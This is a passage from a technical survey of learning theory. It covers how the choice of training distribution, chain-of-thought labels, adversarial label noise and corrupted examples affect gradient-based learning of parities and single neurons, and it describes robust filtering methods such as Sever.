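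Rotationally symmetric inputs are the opposite extreme, because they favour no direction at all. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz note that this makes them the least favourable inputs for any method that treats all directions alike. Their lower bounds cover every such distribution. Let s_ℓ measure how much the label and the length of the input together reveal about spherical harmonics of degree ℓ. Doing better than a random guess at the hidden directions then takes at least on the order of

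- d^(ℓ/2)/s_ℓ examples, for the degree ℓ that makes this smallest, and
- d^ℓ/s_ℓ statistical queries, which stand in for running time, again for the best ℓ.

The degree that needs the fewest examples can differ from the degree that needs the fewest queries. If s₁ = d^(−0.75), s₂ = 1 and d = 1,000, degree 2 takes about 1,000 examples and 1,000,000 queries, while degree 1 takes about 5,600 examples and 180,000 queries. A learner may therefore have to choose between saving data and saving time. Spectral algorithms nearly reach these bounds, but the paper does not analyse SGD. The bound on examples applies only to tests based on low-degree polynomials, not to every efficient algorithm.

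### Choosing the training inputs

If uneven inputs help, a designer can choose them on purpose. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that must predict well on a target distribution D but trains on inputs from another distribution D′. The same rule f labels inputs from both distributions. An algorithm learns with positive distribution shift if, after training on D′, its error rate on D is within ε of the best in the class. The shift is meant to reduce the computation needed to learn f, not the number of examples needed to identify it in principle.

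The significance of such a theorem depends on what the designer may know when choosing D′. If D′ may depend on f itself, Medvedev and colleagues prove that SGD on a suitable network can learn every circuit of polynomial size, even from noisy labels. In their proof, the designer encodes a description of the circuit in the frequencies of certain inputs. To send r bits, the designer fixes r input strings in advance and gives string i probability 3/(5r) if bit i is 1, and 2/(5r) if it is 0. After on the order of r² log r examples, a learner can recover the bits by counting how often each string occurs, and then rebuild the circuit without using any labels. A specially constructed network can carry out this procedure under SGD, just as such networks learn parities by imitating another algorithm.

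The paper calls this encoding "cheating". Whoever designs D′ must already know the answer, and the training doesn't use the labels it is supposed to fit. It is an open question whether every such circuit has some D′ that would let a standard network learn it with standard SGD.

Some distributions that depend on the target help in a more natural way. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), half of the examples have balanced bits, and in the other half the relevant bits are all equal. If k is odd, the label there equals every relevant bit, so the first gradient step already picks these bits out. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) studies inputs whose averages reveal which bits are relevant. Gradient descent can use this information, unlike a kernel chosen without knowledge of the input distribution.

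The stricter definitions allow D′ to depend on D and on the class of targets, but not on f. D′ may be fixed for the whole class or drawn at random from a fixed collection. Medvedev and colleagues show that the random version is equivalent, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of examples, to letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses in advance. Since constant-depth circuits remain cryptographically hard to learn even when the learner chooses its inputs, no such choice of D′ can work for all polynomial-size circuits.

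### One recipe for all parities

For parities, a single D′ works for every set of relevant bits. In half of its inputs the bits are balanced, and in the other half each bit is 1 with probability 1 − 1/d. The averages of yxᵢ for relevant and irrelevant bits then differ by order 1/d, so order d² log d examples are enough to identify the relevant bits. This remains true if a fixed share of the labels, below one half, is flipped at random, although learning noisy parities from balanced bits alone is widely believed to be infeasible. Because the learner finds the exact set of relevant bits, its predictor is correct under any test distribution.

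A network must also learn how to combine the bits. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a layer-by-layer version of SGD on squared loss can train a network with 4d + 6 ReLU neurons to do this.

1. The hidden weights start at zero, and the biases cover all whole numbers from −d − 1 to d + 1. For a neuron with a non-negative bias, the first gradient is proportional to the average of yx.
2. A penalty on the weights sets the smaller averages, which belong to the irrelevant bits, to zero. After one step, these neurons compute ReLU(s + bias) or ReLU(−s + bias), where s is the sum of the relevant bits.
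3. The parity depends only on s and changes sign whenever s moves by 2. A weighted sum of the neurons can reproduce this zigzag, so training the output layer is a convex problem.
4. The network has to be right for every value of s, but balanced bits rarely produce extreme values. The theorem therefore replaces the balanced half of D′ with inputs in which every possible number of ones is equally likely.

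The guarantee requires on the order of d⁹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on accuracy and noise. For d = 50, d⁹ is about 2 × 10¹⁵. The step size and the penalty depend on k, the number of relevant bits, so the learner must know k.

Standard training needed far fewer examples. Medvedev and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on a parity of 25 out of 50 bits, with 0%, 2% or 5% of the labels flipped. They used squared loss, batches of 64 fresh examples and joint training of both layers. After a million steps, or 64 million examples, the network predicted balanced inputs well if half of its training inputs were balanced and half had bits with mean 0.96, but not if it trained on either kind alone.

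Training only on biased data fails because a network can fit that data perfectly without learning how to handle balanced inputs. With mean 0.96, each bit is −1 only 2% of the time, so the 25 relevant bits almost never include more than four −1s. On balanced inputs they usually include around 12. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) reports the same failure and proposes training on biased inputs first and balanced ones later. The success of the mixture suggests that the order matters less than having both kinds of input.

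The method extends to any function of k out of d bits, known as a k-junta. On a suitable D′, about dk + 2^k correlational queries are enough to learn one, even though this kind of query is restricted. In experiments with juntas of seven and nine bits, Medvedev and colleagues mixed balanced inputs with inputs whose means they drew at random. Standard SGD on squared loss learned much faster from the mixture, and for the seven-bit junta the advantage grew with d. Their theorem about gradient training on juntas uses a different loss, and its error bound includes an unspecified constant factor that depends on k.

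### Labelling the intermediate steps

A designer can also keep the inputs unchanged and add more labels. Suppose each example of a parity comes with the running products of its relevant bits, x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each product is the previous one times one new bit. Testing the d candidates for that bit takes only order log d examples, so the learner can find the whole parity one bit at a time. A staircase target is the sum of these products, given as a single label.

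*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows how much difference such labels can make. In its model, a neuron computes an output from a list of numbers, appends it to the list and repeats this with the same weights. The last output is the answer. Language models generate text in a similar way, and their intermediate output is called a chain of thought. One repeated neuron with order ns + s² weights can simulate any network with n inputs and s neurons in order s² steps.

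Because the repeated neuron can compute everything that a network can, learning it from inputs and final answers alone is hard if one-way functions exist. Earlier proofs from 2025 needed stronger cryptographic assumptions. If the training data include every intermediate output, each step becomes a separate example for the neuron. For a neuron that outputs 0 or 1 depending on a threshold, each example is a linear inequality in the weights, so linear programming can find weights that fit all the examples in polynomial time.

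A positive ReLU output equals the weighted sum, and an output of zero means that the sum is at most zero. Squaring the violations of these conditions gives a convex loss. This loss compares the label with the weighted sum before the activation, so unlike the ordinary squared loss, it has a gradient even when the neuron is wrongly inactive.

Magen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary image network on 45,000 images, recorded its internal activations on 4,000 images, and fitted one repeated neuron to these recordings. The original network had a test accuracy of 72.15% and the neuron 72.11%, and their predictions agreed on about 99.5% of test images. The researchers did not use the network's weights to fit the neuron, but the training data came from a network that had already solved the problem. The experiment therefore shows that labelled steps make a known solution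 easy to copy, but not that they make it easy to find one.

Training data can also be hard to learn from when every step is correct. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two sources that always agree on the final answer but reach it by different steps. Data from one source are easy to learn from. Learning from both can be infeasible if each source covers different questions and it is hard to predict from a question which source covers it. This result relies on assumptions about lattices or local pseudorandom generators, and it holds even if every training example names its source. The learner can fit one predictor to each source, and one of the two will usually be right on a new question, but the learner has no efficient way to tell which. Joshi and colleagues also prove that a small set of examples from one source can be more useful than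 a very large unfiltered mixture.

### Does choosing data explain success, or restate it?

Medvedev and colleagues observe that much of the progress in machine learning now comes from finding better training data for largely unchanged algorithms. They propose fixing the function to be learned, instead of the distribution, and asking which training distributions make that function learnable.

If D′ may depend on the target, the existence of a good training set explains little. It is close to saying that training on the set succeeded, and the encoding theorem shows that such a set may contain only a coded answer. Results where D′ depends only on the class explain more, because the same D′ must work for every target in the class. They also led to a prediction that could have failed, namely that mixing biased and balanced bits would let ordinary SGD learn a parity of 25 bits.

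But the designer must know that the target is a parity and have correct labels for inputs that may almost never occur under D. Both requirements are realistic when a program can generate and label examples. The first is not realistic for photographs, because nobody knows which class of functions the target belongs to.

Natural data may be favourable even if nobody has chosen them, since they are rarely as symmetric as balanced bits. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why gradient methods succeed. Their theorems support this for targets with one hidden direction or a few relevant bits. For networks in general, the cryptographic results rule out any method of choosing the input distribution that ignores the particular target.

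## Adversarial label noise: how close squared-loss training comes to the best neuron

Well-chosen inputs help only if their labels are right, and in practice many labels are wrong because annotators make mistakes or sensors fail. Sometimes no function in the class fits the data at all. For a single neuron, theorists now know fairly well how much such errors harm learning, which depends mostly on how freely the errors can vary with the input.

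### Kinds of label noise

The standard models, from mildest to harshest, are:

- Zero-mean noise adds a random number to each label. Its size may depend on the input, but it averages to zero at every input.
- Random flips apply to labels of 1 or −1. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below 1/2.
- Massart noise, also called bounded noise, lets an adversary choose a different flip probability for each input, up to η. If labels are real numbers, the adversary may replace a flipped label with any value.
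- Adversarial label noise allows any labels at all, while the inputs keep their distribution. This is the agnostic setting, and OPT measures the amount of noise.

Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* why random label flips do little harm in principle. If each label is flipped with probability η, a classifier that is wrong on a fraction e of the clean labels disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy ones. With η = 0.1, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 14% and 18% of the noisy labels. The more accurate classifier still has fewer disagreements, so a learner can pick the one with the fewest.

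Massart noise can reverse this order. Suppose labels flip with probability 0.45 on a tenth of the inputs and never elsewhere. A classifier that is wrong only on that tenth disagrees with 5.5% of the noisy labels. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of all inputs, all outside that tenth, disagrees with 9.5%, although its true error rate is half as high. The correct function still has the fewest disagreements, 4.5%, but a search can no longer rely on the ranking of the other classifiers to find it.

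### How label errors tilt the gradient

Let v be the weights of the best neuron and ξ = y − σ(v·x) the label error. Half the gradient of the expected squared loss is

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ′(w·x) x] − E[ξ σ′(w·x) x].

The first average is what clean labels would give, and a step against it usually moves w towards v. The second average comes from the label errors. If ξ averages to zero at every input, then so does ξ times any function of the input, so the second average is zero for every w and the noise doesn't bias the expected gradient. On a finite sample the second average is only close to zero, and Frei and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach OPT + ε.

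An adversary can give the tilt a direction by choosing errors that depend on the input. But if the activation's slope is at most 1 and the inputs have mean square at most 1 in every direction, the tilt has length at most √OPT, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Even a small amount of label noise can create a bad local minimum. Take a ReLU neuron and standard Gaussian inputs, and let the label be v·x where v·x is positive and 0.2|v·x| where it is negative. The best neuron is v, and OPT is 0.02. With clean labels, gradient flow turns towards v from every direction except the exact opposite one. With these labels, it turns away from v if the starting angle from v exceeds 150°, and it ends at −0.2v. That neuron fits the labels exactly where v·x is negative but predicts 0 where v·x is positive, so its loss is 0.5, or 25 times OPT. In high dimensions, random starts are at about 90° to v, so they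 almost never lead to this minimum.

### Gradient descent on the squared loss itself

The proof by Frei and colleagues follows the distance between w and v, which starts at 1. Let L be the activation's largest slope and γ its smallest slope over the weighted sums that can occur in training. If γ is positive, the outputs differ by at least γ times the difference between w·x and v·x. Half of the pull towards v then offsets the tilt, apart from a remainder of order (L/γ)·OPT. The distance keeps shrinking until the loss is at most a constant times OPT, and because it cannot shrink forever, the loss must reach that level.

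That constant, 12(L/γ)³ + 2, grows quickly as the activation flattens. It is 98 for a leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 on negative numbers, and 12,002 for slope 0.1. For tanh and inputs of length at most 1, the weighted sums can reach 2 during training, where the slope is only 0.07, so the constant is about 34,000. The squared output of the best tanh neuron is at most 0.58 on such inputs, so the bound is informative only if OPT is below about 0.00002. These constants come from the proof, and actual training may do much better.

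For the ReLU, γ is 0. On an input where the trained neuron is barely active and v·x is very negative, the two outputs nearly agree even though the weighted sums are far apart. The pull can then be too weak to offset the tilt. Frei and colleagues instead bound the harm from the tilt by the product of ‖w − v‖, √OPT and a bound on the norm of the inputs, then replace ‖w − v‖ with its maximum of 1. This gives a bound of order √OPT, and they were unsure whether the square root was necessary or an artefact of the proof.

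Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022) point out in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* that, for Gaussian data, the length of the inputs multiplies the bound by √d. With d = 1,000 and OPT = 0.0001, √(d·OPT) is 0.32, while always predicting 0 gives a loss of about 0.5.

The square root is unnecessary, at least for well-spread inputs. Under Yehudai and Shamir's spread condition, the pull contributes at least c‖w − v‖² for some constant c, while the tilt subtracts at most about √OPT · ‖w − v‖. The pull therefore exceeds the tilt until ‖w − v‖ falls to about √OPT/c, where the loss is of order OPT/c². In their 2023 paper on sharpness, Wang and colleagues credit a 2022 paper with proving a constant-factor bound for gradient descent on the squared loss, for a family of continuous input distributions that includes the Gaussian.

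Awasthi and colleagues proved a constant-factor bound for a ReLU with a bias, which no polynomial-time algorithm had achieved before under adversarial label noise. The bound assumes Gaussian inputs and a best neuron whose bias is at most a constant multiple of the length of its weight vector. If the bias is far larger, the neuron is either zero on almost all inputs or linear on almost all inputs. Training starts from a random direction with the bias at zero. With at least constant probability, one of the first poly(d, 1/ε) steps gives a loss of at most a constant times OPT, plus ε. A learner can repeat the run and use fresh data to find the best step. The result extends to other input distributions with bounded fourth moments and enough spread in every direction, possibly including some discrete ones.

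### Sharpness

In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues avoid the zero slope of an inactive ReLU by running SGD on a convex substitute for the squared loss. For a ReLU, the substitute on one example is

½ ReLU(w·x)² − y(w·x),

with gradient (ReLU(w·x) − y)x. The proof has to show that minimising the substitute also makes the squared loss small.

The key property is sharpness. A loss is μ-sharp around v if the inner product of its gradient at w with w − v is at least μ‖w − v‖². To simplify the argument that follows, suppose that v has length 1, the activation is a ReLU and the inputs have mean square at most 1 in every direction.

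1. Start with clean labels. The gradient times w − v is then the average of |ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(v·x)| · |w·x − v·x|, so no input makes a negative contribution, as in Yehudai and Shamir's proof.
2. Keep only the inputs for which v·x is at least some margin m > 0. If w·x is positive, the input contributes (w·x − v·x)². If w·x is negative, the outputs still differ by at least m, so the input still contributes. In the squared-loss gradient it would contribute nothing.
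3. If w·x is extremely negative, this contribution is much smaller than (w·x − v·x)². The assumption on the tails makes such inputs rare enough to ignore. The remaining inputs vary in every direction, so the total is at least μ‖w − v‖², where μ depends on the margin, the tails and the amount of variation.
4. Now add the label errors. They can reduce the total by at most √OPT · ‖w − v‖. At least half of it therefore remains as long as ‖w − v‖ is at least 2√OPT/μ.
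5. SGD thus shrinks the distance by a constant factor per step until it reaches about 2√OPT/μ. At that point the squared loss is at most 2·OPT + 2‖w − v‖², or (2 + 8/μ²)·OPT.

For standard Gaussian inputs the calculation is much shorter. The average of ReLU(w·x)x is w/2, so with clean labels the gradient of the substitute loss is (w − v)/2. With label errors, its minimum moves to 2E[yx], which is at most 2√OPT from v. By the triangle inequality, the squared loss there is at most 9·OPT. In the example with the bad local minimum at −0.2v, the substitute loss removes that minimum, but its only minimum, 2E[yx] = 0.8v, has a squared loss of 0.04, twice that of the best neuron. Training on the squared loss would reach the best neuron from most starting points.

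For other inputs, the constant can be very large. In the general theorem, it grows like 1/μ², where μ is proportional to the margin times the square of the guaranteed variation. If the margin and the variation are both 0.1, 1/μ² is a million, even without the other factors.

The number of steps grows only with log(1/ε) because the sampling noise in the gradient shrinks along with the distance to v. The algorithm clips very large labels so that a few cannot dominate a batch. If the probability that an input extends beyond r falls like r^(−k), with k above 4, the algorithm needs on the order of d(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000·d for k = 5 and 100·d for k = 6. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives a constant-factor guarantee under similar margin and tail conditions when the data come from several groups with different input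 distributions.

### Neurons that are rarely active

A constant factor is harder to get if the best neuron is active on only a small fraction p of the inputs. For example, the neuron ReLU(v·x − 3) is active on a fraction p = 0.00135 of Gaussian inputs. If the learner knows the threshold 3 and starts with weights of length 1 at 90° to v, the pull towards v is p², while the tilt can be as large as √(p·OPT). The pull is certain to exceed the tilt only if OPT is below p³, or about 0.0000000025. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.0002, which is about 80,000 times that limit.

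The pull is relatively stronger when w starts closer to v. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, prove that projected gradient descent on the squared loss reaches a constant times OPT if sin(θ/2) ≤ 1/t, where θ is the starting angle between w and v and t is the threshold. For t = 3, this means starting within 39° of v. To find such a start, they replace each label with a yes or no for whether it exceeds a small cut-off, then learn which side of a plane gives a yes.

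Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma study a learner that can query the label of any input it chooses, although an adversary may have corrupted that label. With clean labels, the learner would need about 1/p random queries to find an input with a non-zero label and about d more queries near that input to recover the neuron. Their algorithm needs roughly the same total under adversarial noise, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and p = 0.00135, d + 1/p is about 1,700. A learner that can only select from a pool of m random inputs needs on the order of d/(p log m) labels even if they are clean, and for the same d and p, d/p is about 740,000 before dividing by log m.

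### Unknown activations

If the activation may be any non-decreasing function, the squared-loss gradient can point the wrong way. For a known activation, an earlier 2025 algorithm avoids this by smoothing the activation, with less smoothing as w gets closer to v. A learner that doesn't know the activation cannot compute the smoothed slope, so in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, Wang and colleagues estimate the missing direction, the part of v perpendicular to the current w, instead of following the gradient of a loss.

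1. Group the inputs by the value of w·x. Within each group, average the label times the part of x perpendicular to w. Apart from the effect of label errors, this average points in the missing direction.
2. The length of the average shows how much a group reveals about v. Take the outer product of each average with itself and average these matrices over the groups, so that the most informative groups count most.
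3. The resulting matrix is large in the missing direction, which a spectral method can estimate. Move w that way and repeat.

The constant in the resulting bound does not depend on the activation, the dimension d or the length of the weight vector. The number of examples grows like d², and the method also covers discontinuous activations, such as the sign function. But it needs Gaussian inputs. Nobody has an efficient constant-factor algorithm for a broader class of inputs, even for a known ReLU with an arbitrary bias.

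### Arbitrary inputs rule out a constant factor

The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues cites a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss within a constant factor of the best ReLU neuron's on every bounded input distribution, even if it may return a predictor that isn't a ReLU neuron. An efficient algorithm with such a guarantee therefore needs a further assumption on the inputs. The hardness result is consistent with the bound of Frei and colleagues for strictly increasing activations on arbitrary bounded inputs, because the constant in that bound tends to infinity as the activation's smallest slope tends to zero.

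The weaker √OPT target is still achievable. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues cites an algorithm whose loss is of order W√OPT, where W is the maximum length of the weight vector, for any inputs with bounded second moments and labels between 0 and 1.

Massart noise is already enough to rule out a constant-factor guarantee for statistical query methods. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise*, construct ReLU problems in which at least two thirds of the labels are exactly right at every input. The best neuron's loss shrinks faster than any power of 1/log d, but a learner making a polynomial number of reasonably accurate queries cannot get its loss below some fixed power of 1/log d. There are so many possible inputs that a learner hardly ever sees the same one twice, so it cannot recover the clean labels by taking a majority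 vote at each input. Inputs with different labels also have nearly the same low-degree averages, which makes them hard to tell apart using queries. The paper also cites an efficient algorithm for Massart noise that works if the inputs are not too concentrated in any one place.

### The cost of OPT + ε on Gaussian inputs

With Gaussian inputs, learning can come within a constant factor of the best neuron's error, OPT, but removing that factor is computationally hard. Frei and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that reaching OPT + ε for a ReLU on Gaussian inputs is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise.

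*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) gives a different argument. If an algorithm could always find a neuron that correlates with the labels almost as well as the best one does, a learner could use it to fit a two-layer network one neuron at a time, each time adding the neuron that best reduces the remaining error. Labels from a two-layer network count as adversarial noise when the learner fits a single neuron, so the algorithm would have to handle them. But some two-layer networks are hard for every statistical query method to learn efficiently, so no such method can efficiently find the single neuron either.

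Frei and colleagues cite an algorithm that still achieves a constant factor close to 1. It reaches (1 + δ)·OPT + ε for any fixed δ > 0, but the predictor it returns is not a single neuron. The hardness results imply that its running time must grow faster than any polynomial in 1/δ as δ shrinks, because otherwise it could also reach OPT + ε efficiently.

### Polynomial regression: absolute or squared loss

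The standard method for reaching OPT + ε is polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial of degree k in the inputs instead of a neuron. The problem is convex, and the running time is about d^k. If some polynomial of degree k is within ε of the best neuron in root-mean-square distance, then by the triangle inequality its root-mean-square error on the labels is at most √OPT + ε. Least squares finds a polynomial at least as good.

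In classification, the error guarantee depends on the choice of loss. Suppose the labels are 1 or −1 and OPT is the error rate of the best halfspace, a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum minus a threshold. Each label that the halfspace gets wrong differs from its output by 2, so the average absolute difference is 2·OPT. A polynomial close to the halfspace therefore has an average absolute error of little more than 2·OPT, and with a well-chosen cut-off its error rate is at most half that average. Absolute loss thus guarantees an error rate of at most OPT + ε. Under squared loss, each wrong label adds 4 to the total loss, and the same kind of argument guarantees only about 4·OPT. If the best halfspace is wrong on 1% of the labels, the guarantee is about 1% with absolute loss and about 4% with squared loss.

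Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that statistical query methods can hardly improve on absolute-loss regression for classification. In the proof, an adversary chooses labels that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree k but still correlated with the target. Such labels have an information exponent above k, so low-degree averages give no information about the target. By linear programming duality, the largest correlation such labels can have with the target, if they lie between −1 and 1, equals the average absolute distance from the target to the nearest polynomial of degree k. The adversary's labels can therefore be more strongly correlated with the target when polynomials of degree k approximate it badly.

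For neurons with real-valued outputs, squared-loss regression is essentially the best correlational method, but a more general statistical query method might do better. For a ReLU, the exponent of d is of order (1/ε)^(4/3) for correlational queries and at least of order 1/ε for general ones, where ε is the excess in root-mean-square error. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 and d = 100 give about 10⁴³ for correlational queries and at least 10²⁰ for general ones. The bounds from 2020 were far weaker, with an exponent of order (1/ε)^(1/36), or only about 1.1 for ε = 0.01.

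A weaker benchmark only partly reduces the complexity of learning. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2026) require the learner only to match the error that the best halfspace has after Gaussian noise of size s perturbs the inputs. When s is at least ε, the exponent of d is still at least of order 1/s² + log(1/ε), close to the exponent that absolute-loss regression needs.

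Cryptographic results extend the hardness to algorithms beyond those that use statistical queries. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves error OPT + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), for any c > 0, even for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. They assume that learning with errors (LWE) cannot be solved in time 2^(d^(1−a)) for any constant a > 0. Hu's new LWE algorithm is slower than that, so it does not refute the assumption. The excluded accuracy is modest, since 1/√(ln d) is still 0.27 for d = 1,000,000. The theorem covers classification, not ReLU regression under squared loss.

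## Corrupted examples: filtering, robust gradients and tests of the input assumption

Adversarial label noise leaves the inputs alone, so the learner can still rely on their distribution. Faulty measurements and fake user accounts can corrupt the inputs as well, and squared-loss training is then much easier to mislead. The standard models are:

- Bounded contamination, also called nasty noise. The adversary inspects n clean examples and replaces up to a fraction η of them, inputs and labels alike, with anything.
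- Malicious noise. Each example independently has probability η of coming from the adversary, who therefore cannot choose which clean examples disappear.
- Heavy contamination. The adversary removes nothing but may add any number of examples, even more than there are clean ones.

In each case the learner has to predict well on clean data. Here η is the contamination rate, not a step size, and ε is still the accuracy.

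### What a few bad points do to an average

If a fraction η of the points lies at distance R from the rest, all in the same direction, the average moves by about ηR, and R can be arbitrarily large. The gradient of the training loss is an average over examples. For a linear predictor, each example contributes 2(w·x − y)x, and the adversary controls both the residual w·x − y and the input x. An input of length 1,000 with a residual of 1,000 contributes a vector of length 2,000,000, so one such example in a million moves the average gradient by about 2.

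When the data are single numbers, there are simple remedies. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) analyses them for an adversary who only adds points. If the clean data are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the median moves by only about 2.5ησ, or 0.025σ for η = 1%. If we know only that the standard deviation is at most σ, we can use a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest 2η of the points and averages the rest. Any bad point that remains is within about σ/√η of the true mean, so together the remaining bad points can move the average by about η · σ/√η = σ√η, or 0.1σ for η = 1%.

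Taking the median of each gradient coordinate lets the adversary shift all d coordinates by about ησ, for a total shift of about ησ√d. Throwing away the longest vectors doesn't help much either. Standard Gaussian vectors in 10,000 dimensions have length about 100, so a bad vector of length 100 is not unusually long. If 1% of the data are copies of one such vector, the average moves by 1.

But those copies stand out because they raise the variance along their common direction from 1 to about 100. More generally, bad points that shift the average by s must lie about s/η away, which adds about s²/η to the variance in that direction. If the variance is at most of order σ² in every direction, the shift is at most of order σ√η, whatever the dimension. So a learner can look for the direction with the largest variance and remove the points responsible for it.

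### Sever: filtering the gradients

One way to use such a filter is to compute every example's gradient at each training step, filter them, and step against the mean of what remains. This is robust gradient descent. It works, but a round of filtering costs more than a gradient step and often removes few points. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, ran the filter only when training had settled:

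1. Train on all the examples until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the final weights and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most. An example's score is the square of its component in that direction.
4. If the scores are small in total, stop. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove every example above it, and retrain.

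The random cut-off removes each example with a probability proportional to its score, so when bad examples account for most of the total score, the filter removes more bad examples than good ones on average. When the total score is small, the average gradient is close to the true one by the variance argument, so the true gradient is also nearly zero.

Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, at all weights. Given enough data, Sever then has at least a 9/10 probability of returning weights where the gradient of the expected clean loss has length at most of order σ√η. The bound does not depend on d. If the loss is convex, these weights bring it close to its minimum, but for a network they are only an approximate stationary point and may predict badly. The theorem for linear regression with squared loss also needs on the order of d⁵/η² examples,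 or 10¹⁴ for d = 100 and η = 1%.

The experiments used far less data. One used ridge regression, which is linear regression on squared loss with a penalty on the weights. The labels enter the gradient only through the average of yx, so Diakonikolas and colleagues added near-copies of a single example, chosen so that their products yx cancel the clean ones, which pushes the best weights to zero. This example needs neither an extreme input nor an extreme label, and most of the simpler defences removed mainly good data. On a drug-design dataset with 10% outliers, Sever had a mean squared test error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without outliers.

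The other main experiment trained a linear classifier to recognise spam. Without outliers, its error was 3%. With 1% outliers, Sever's highest error under any attack was 7.3%, while the other defences' highest errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% outliers, Sever's error reached 13.5%. Some outliers were at first classified correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until it had removed other outliers. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less for the six attacks that had done the most damage.

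### Squared loss with one hidden direction

*Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (Das, Chatterjee and Batra, 2026) gives a guarantee for squared loss that needs far fewer examples and also covers some nonlinear targets. It studies single-index models in which the label noise has standard deviation σ and an adversary then replaces a fraction η of the examples. The learner knows the link function f, which must be twice differentiable. This condition excludes the ReLU but allows tanh, z², and the GELU and Swish activations, which dip below zero before they rise.

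The proof starts with the shape of the expected loss near the hidden direction v. At v, half the squared loss has curvature E f′(z)² in every direction perpendicular to v and E z²f′(z)² along v, where z is a standard Gaussian. For f(z) = z², these are 4 and 12. As w moves away from v, the curvature changes by at most the distance times a constant that also comes from averages over one Gaussian variable. The loss is therefore convex within a fixed radius of v, whatever the dimension d. For z², this argument gives a radius of about 0.03.

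The algorithm first has to get into this convex basin and then descend.

1. Square the labels. The average of y²xxᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix plus c·vvᵀ, so its leading eigenvector is v whenever c is positive. The squaring is the same label transformation that lowers the information exponent of He₃ from 3 to 2.
2. Estimate this eigenvector by a method that tolerates corrupted examples. The result captures all but a share of order √η of the largest variance. Since the captured variance falls with the square of the angle to v, the angle can still be of order η^(1/4).
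3. From there, run robust gradient descent with a new batch at each step. The estimated gradient is wrong by at most order √η · ‖w − v‖ + σ√η. The first part shrinks as w approaches v, because the clean residuals then shrink too and bad gradients have less variation to hide in.
4. Convexity shrinks the distance to v by a constant factor per step, until it is of order σ√η.

Ignoring constants, for η = 0.0001 and σ = 1, the spectral start has an error of 0.1 and gradient descent reduces it to 0.01. The number of examples is nearly proportional to d, and the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

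The theorem tolerates a constant fraction of bad examples, meaning one that doesn't shrink as d grows, but that fraction can be very small. The starting point has to be inside the basin, so the limit on η contains the fourth power of the basin's radius, which is about one in a million for z². The eigenvector determines v only up to sign, so unless f is even, the learner also has to find the right sign. For linear regression, other algorithms reach an error of order ση up to logarithms, and Das and colleagues leave open whether that is possible in this setting.

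The usual proofs cannot show that plain SGD can do the same. They split each step into the expected step and a random error with mean zero, and rely on the random errors to cancel. Over a million steps, independent errors of size 1 add up to only about 1,000. But if an adversary controls 1% of the examples and each pushes the weights by 1 in the same direction, the pushes add up to 10,000. More data does not help, because the adversary's total grows in proportion to the number of steps. The adversary has also seen the whole dataset, so even the examples it leaves unchanged are no longer independent draws.

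### Why minimising the training error can cost 2η

In classification, a single example can add at most one mistake to the count, however far away its input is. This limits the damage but does not remove it. Take 1,000 examples with labels 1 or −1, and suppose an adversary replaces 50 of them, so that η = 5%. The true function disagrees with at most 50 labels in the corrupted set, so the function with the fewest disagreements also has at most 50. Those may all be on clean examples, and the function may also be wrong on the 50 clean examples that the adversary removed. It can therefore make up to 100 mistakes on the original data, an error rate of 2η.

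No other method that returns a fixed function can do better in general. Suppose two candidate functions differ only at one input x*, which has probability 2η, and the adversary flips half of the labels there. The data then look the same whichever function is true, and a learner that chooses the wrong one has error 2η.

Finding the function with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard in the worst case, even for halfspaces, so reaching 2η efficiently requires another method. Polynomial regression with absolute loss handles adversarial label noise on Gaussian inputs, but it fails if even one input is corrupted, because polynomials grow so fast. At an input 100 times farther from the origin, a cubic can be a million times larger.

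Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues solved this in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025). Their filter compares the training inputs with a clean, unlabelled reference sample, using polynomials instead of directions.

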